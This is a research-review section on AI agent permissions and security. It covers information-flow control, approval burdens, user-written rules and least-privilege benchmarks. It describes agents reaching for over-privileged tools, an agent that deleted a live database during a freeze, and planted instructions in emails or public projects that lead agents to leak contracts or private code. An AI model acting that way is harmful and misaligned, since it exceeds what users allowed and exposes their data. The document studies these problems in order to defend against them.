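Some tasks can't avoid untrusted text. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data is d. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence works for all the data D that the agent might meet:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

"Send my last three emails to Alice" is a data-independent task because the agent makes the same calls whatever the emails contain. "Do the things on the list Bob sent me" is data dependent because the calls depend on what is on the list. In AgentDojo, about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data dependent, compared with 5% of the office workspace tasks, which helps explain why the banking and Slack results fell furthest. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

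A person can resolve such cases by approving the action. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind Fides, base their reply on this. They think the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control, because researchers count a task as failed if Fides blocks one of its calls but let the undefended agent make every call freely. A cautious company would have a person approve each consequential action, as some coding assistants already do. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task, and the total number of approvals it needs.

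They also built an agent, Prudentia, on top of Fides. Fides doesn't give its planning model the policies, so the model may open hidden text unnecessarily. Prudentia gives the model each tool's policy and the conversation's label. Before opening any hidden text, the model has to explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the text. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If the model needs the text only to answer a question, it can open the text without asking, because no later action depends on it.

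With GPT-5, the difference on AgentDojo was large.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels and policy checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

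Prudentia with no approvals did about as well as the basic agent with unlimited approvals, but the advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for Fides, and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). It also cost more, at roughly 4 to 6 US cents per task, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for Fides.

On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. But WASP has only two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and voting for a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

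No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval, and assumed that a person would accept the legitimate ones and stop the malicious ones. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because Prudentia requests approval less often and each decision matters more. Suppose the email with ten jobs also contains an eleventh, in small print, to send the contracts to a stranger. A person approving each call separately might notice the eleventh. But if they endorse the whole email after a quick look, all of it becomes trusted, and a shop that relies on the trusted action policy alone will let the agent send the contracts.

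Prudentia has no similar shortcut for declassification. Its designers reasoned that whether private information should be released depends on the situation, so the user has to approve each call that would release it.

### What an outsider or a user can work out

Even with correct labels and no exceptions, an agent's behaviour can reveal private information. Suppose the shop's agent opens a recruitment agency's public web page only when a medical certificate shows that an employee will be away for months. A policy that treats opening a public page as harmless will allow the visit. The request contains nothing from the certificate, but an agency that knows the agent's routine can tell that an employee is ill.

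The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove leaves this out. It is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if an outsider can't distinguish the data d₁ from d₂. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such sequence,

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

The condition compares the results of the same calls on different data, so it doesn't cover what the outsider learns from the agent's choice of calls. A stronger property, non-interference, covers both, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive for practical use because it would in effect stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

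Inference from permitted records is harder still, because there may be no forbidden flow to find. Suppose the shop's managers may read the monthly payroll total but not individual salaries. The total was €31,000 in March and €27,500 in April, and the only change was that one person left. A manager asks the agent why the total fell, and the agent subtracts:

31,000 − 27,500 = 3,500.

The difference between the two totals is the salary of the person who left. Managers may read both totals, so under the rule for combining labels they may also read the difference, and the agent may send it to them. The same managers could not have read that salary in the salary file. A join can be only as strict as the labels it combines, so it can't express that two harmless figures become sensitive together.

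The shop could add a rule against releasing that combination, but somebody would have to think of the combination first, and the next one might involve holiday dates or parking records. A manager can also do this subtraction without an agent, so it makes more sense to change the totals. If the shop rounded them to the nearest €10,000, both months would show €30,000, but managers would find that figure less useful for planning their budgets.

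## Who writes the rules, and how much permission a task needs

The shop can stop its agent from working out a salary only if somebody writes a rule against it. An enforcement point can't correct a rule that allows too much, so the protection it gives depends on who decides what the agent may do and how well they decide. The user is the obvious person to decide, because their data and money are at risk.

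### What people share with an assistant

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant, and removed two for invalid answers. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. They could always share, share this once, refuse this once or always refuse. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't need. The researchers warned participants that this might happen.

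The researchers had already worked out which data each tool needed, so they could count both permissions that were unnecessary and permissions that were missing. They also asked participants to choose the data they thought necessary.

| Was the data needed? | Did the participant think so? | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11% refused |
| Yes | No | 33% refused |
| No | Yes | 78% allowed |
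| No | No | 38% allowed |

Participants wrongly allowed requests far more often than they wrongly refused them. Even when they correctly judged that the assistant didn't need a piece of data, they shared it more than a third of the time. 97% of them shared unnecessary data at least once.

They were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it, but shared the name of their online workspace in about 89% of cases where the task didn't require it. Some of the refusals may not be mistakes, since a person can reasonably choose not to use a service that requires their social security number.

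### Predicting the user's choice

An agent may need twenty decisions from its user in a day, which is tolerable in a study but not in regular use. Wu and colleagues therefore used the study's answers to build an assistant that predicts what a user would decide. It gives a language model examples of the user's earlier choices and combines the result with the choices of similar users. It matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a user, and history from one to four queries improved it by 10.8%.

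The assistant had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If these figures describe decisions to share, they imply that participants chose to share in about 70% of cases, which fits how readily they shared in the rest of the study. Out of 1,000 decisions, the assistant would then release data against the user's wishes in about 46 and withhold data the user would have shared in about 103.

Both numbers measure disagreement with the user, who may also be wrong. A user who shares too much trains an assistant to do the same, and every one of those decisions counts as accurate.

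Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the assistant decided only the cases it was confident about. That still leaves an error rate of 5.6%. Suppose an agent makes 20 such decisions a day and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a day is

1 − 0.944²⁰ ≈ 68%.

To keep the chance of any error in a month of 600 decisions below 5%, the error rate p would have to satisfy

p ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/600) ≈ 0.000085,

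or about one error in 11,700 decisions. Real errors probably aren't independent. Participants tended to make consistent choices within a subject such as finance, so an assistant that misjudges somebody's attitude to passport scans will probably repeat the mistake. The errors would then fall on fewer days, with more of them on each. The expected number is 20 × 0.056, or about 1.1 a day, in either case.

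### Rules that users write themselves

Users could avoid the guessing by writing their own rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised the same scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for what the user had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

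One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The last 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

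| Who decided | Overreach wrongly allowed | Requests for approval per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| A model, with doubtful cases sent to the participant | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| The participant's own rules | 60.4% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model was less certain and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

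Few necessary actions were left undone in any group. People who decided on every action completed 94.1% of the necessary ones, and those with the model completed 96.9%. In the group with rules, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 necessary actions, not counting any that participants refused when asked.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. The agent therefore asked them about 199 of its 245 attempts at overreach, and they approved 133. "Never" rules blocked another 31 attempts, and "allow" rules let 15 through. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything the task needed. Participants didn't know in advance what the agent would try, and only 10 of the 35 chose that rule.

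People with rules accepted two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. The figures aren't fully comparable, because requests covered by a "never" rule were refused automatically and not shown. But even counting those refusals, people with rules allowed more overreach overall. It isn't clear why. Perhaps setting rules made them less careful afterwards, though the study can't test this.

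Yan also counts any action the task didn't include as overreach, even if the user would welcome it. At least 84% of each group agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many were probably happy with the result. Other approvals are harder to explain this way, because participants had said before the simulation that the agent should never do certain things. When 56 such actions later came up for approval, they accepted 24.

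The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the last people to join all went into the group with rules. An analysis of only the 94 participants from the initial random assignment gave a similar result.

A rule about deletion also depends on software that can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier that does this from a tool's name and description, and simulated "never" rules on 120 tools. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

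### Conseca's policy for each task

A single rule for all spending or all deletion has to cover very different situations. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task instead. A policy generator bases the policy on the user's request, the tools' documentation, and context that the developer has marked as trusted. Ordinary software then checks each action the agent proposes against that policy. If the policy forbids an action, the agent gets an explanation and can propose something else or ask the user to confirm.

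Suppose the shop's clerk asks the agent to tell the courier that a parcel is late. The generator could look up the courier in the shop's own directory and write:

`allow send_email if recipient = "help@kessler.example"`

The agent then opens the mailbox and finds a message with a planted instruction to send the customer list to another address. The instruction may mislead the agent, but the generator never receives it, so the policy still allows sending only to the courier's address. Progent generates its initial policies in a similar way, but a model may propose changes to them after the agent has read outside material.

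Somebody still has to decide what to trust, as with the labels in Fides. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* identifies two further weaknesses in Conseca. Its security depends on the generator writing a sound policy, and a hijacked agent may work out what the policy allows and combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

The user's request may also be ambiguous. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem with PAuth, another system that derives permissions from the wording of a task. If an attacker has altered the request, PAuth may derive permissions broader than the user intended.

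### Local analysis or an upload

Even a perfect policy generator can't say what a task requires until it knows how the agent will do it. The agent in Zhou and Zhang's report task can analyse records locally or upload data to a hosted service. In one version, the upload contains a wider dataset than the approved records. The two plans then require

A(local) = {read approved records, run local analysis}

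A(hosted) = {read wider dataset, upload data to service}.

If the user grants G = {read approved records, run local analysis}, the local plan satisfies A(π) ⊆ G and the hosted plan doesn't. The agent can carry out the local plan without asking for more permission.

If the agent has already chosen the hosted plan, reducing that plan's permissions won't help. The user will get a request to approve an upload and will have no reason to suspect that a local analysis would have been enough.

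MiniScope works at this later stage. It takes a plan that the agent has proposed and selects permissions to cover it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how it arranges OAuth scopes by which contain which, then makes the remaining choices with an integer program, a standard method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In simplified form, let xₛ be 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cₛ be the scope's cost. The program minimises

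Σ cₛ xₛ

on condition that at least one selected scope covers each operation in the plan.

The costs matter when either of two scopes would be enough for the task and neither contains the other. To find out whether a customer has written this week, the shop's agent could read either the sender and date of every message in the company or the full text of messages in the complaints folder. If the first scope has a cost of 2 and the second a cost of 3, the program selects the first. Whoever sets the costs is making a policy decision, because another company might reasonably reverse them.

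An agent may have to look at the data before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and approving the rest later. For the report, the agent might need to see only the column headings and row count to tell whether a local analysis will work.

### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

Agents with a choice of permitted tools don't reliably pick the least powerful one that can do the task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task alone. For example, an agent that has to record an employee's new manager can use the personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database.

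The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns and can try again or use another ordinary tool. The researchers count a violation if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models used powerful tools unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Setbacks made this more likely. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but used one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Nobody was attacking these agents, so a company can expect agents to use powerful tools unnecessarily when a server is merely unreliable.

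Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not solve the problem. It reduced one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but increased another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though less after repeated failures. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little change in its scores on general tests.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried simply telling the agent how powerful each tool is. They added a label to every description with the type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the labels. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with these results for Qwen3.5-397B:

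| What the agent received | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to prefer the least powerful tool | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly delayed the agent's use of a powerful tool, as the columns after the first show. The first column of figures gives the benchmark's own measure, by which the labels halved the problem. But that measure doesn't count the use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary one once, even though a second attempt with any of them would have worked. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool and then used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using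 the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it repeated its first call, which worked.

When labels in the same format gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege, no model reduced its early use of powerful tools, so the information about privilege seems to have caused the reduction. On two smaller models, most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege ratings with random values. This doesn't show what would happen if an attacker deliberately gave a dangerous tool a low rating, so the labels have to come from a source that outsiders can't edit.

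An agent can also avoid powerful tools by giving up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Adding the instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%, probably because the instruction includes advice to try again. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging any least-privilege method by its wrong refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. Both studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may behave differently.

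### Asking too often or granting too much

An agent with very few permissions has to keep asking for more. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, then looked at five commercial agents. In the commercial agents, the only alternative to constant requests tended to be a model's judgement, which users couldn't always control. Few systems in the research literature let users change or withdraw a permission they had already given.

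Frequent permission requests take time and may not add much safety. In Yan's study, even people who decided every action allowed 40% of the overreach. Writing rules reduced the number of requests, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter (129 seconds on average, compared with 142). The saving could become worthwhile over weeks of use.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a company whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests. People who approve requests this often get used to saying yes, though the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

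Standing permission avoids the interruptions but leaves the agent with access it isn't using. Replit's agent could delete the live database because it kept its access during the freeze. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub token. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can reach. An instruction planted in a public project reportedly led an agent with such access to copy private code to a public location.

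Zhou and Zhang recommend reusing an approval for later calls within its limits, which is a compromise between the two approaches. Yan similarly suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could propose a permanent rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients.

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions for a short time and charging the agent for them. The owner sets a small baseline that the agent always holds and an outer limit it can't exceed. In between, the agent can borrow permissions and pay for each minute from a budget that refills slowly. In simplified form,

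cost per minute = s × Σ w,

where w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the session comes closer to combining all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third at any price.

In their example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public project. It has already read comments from strangers, so s is 1.5 and reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public project adds a second property, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent borrows both for 20 minutes, it pays 240 units. If it reads for six minutes to find the fault and then adds write access for another six, it pays

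6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93.

The rate in the second period is 14 instead of 12 because repeated requests cost extra. The agent in the cheaper plan also holds write access for less than a third of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the full system with a real agent. The experiment with labels suggests that showing an agent the cost may not be enough to change its choices, so the system would have to rely largely on the enforced budget. The budget also limits only how long the agent holds a permission, and a leak can take seconds. The proposal is to forbid actions whose misuse can't be undone, or to require a person's approval each time.
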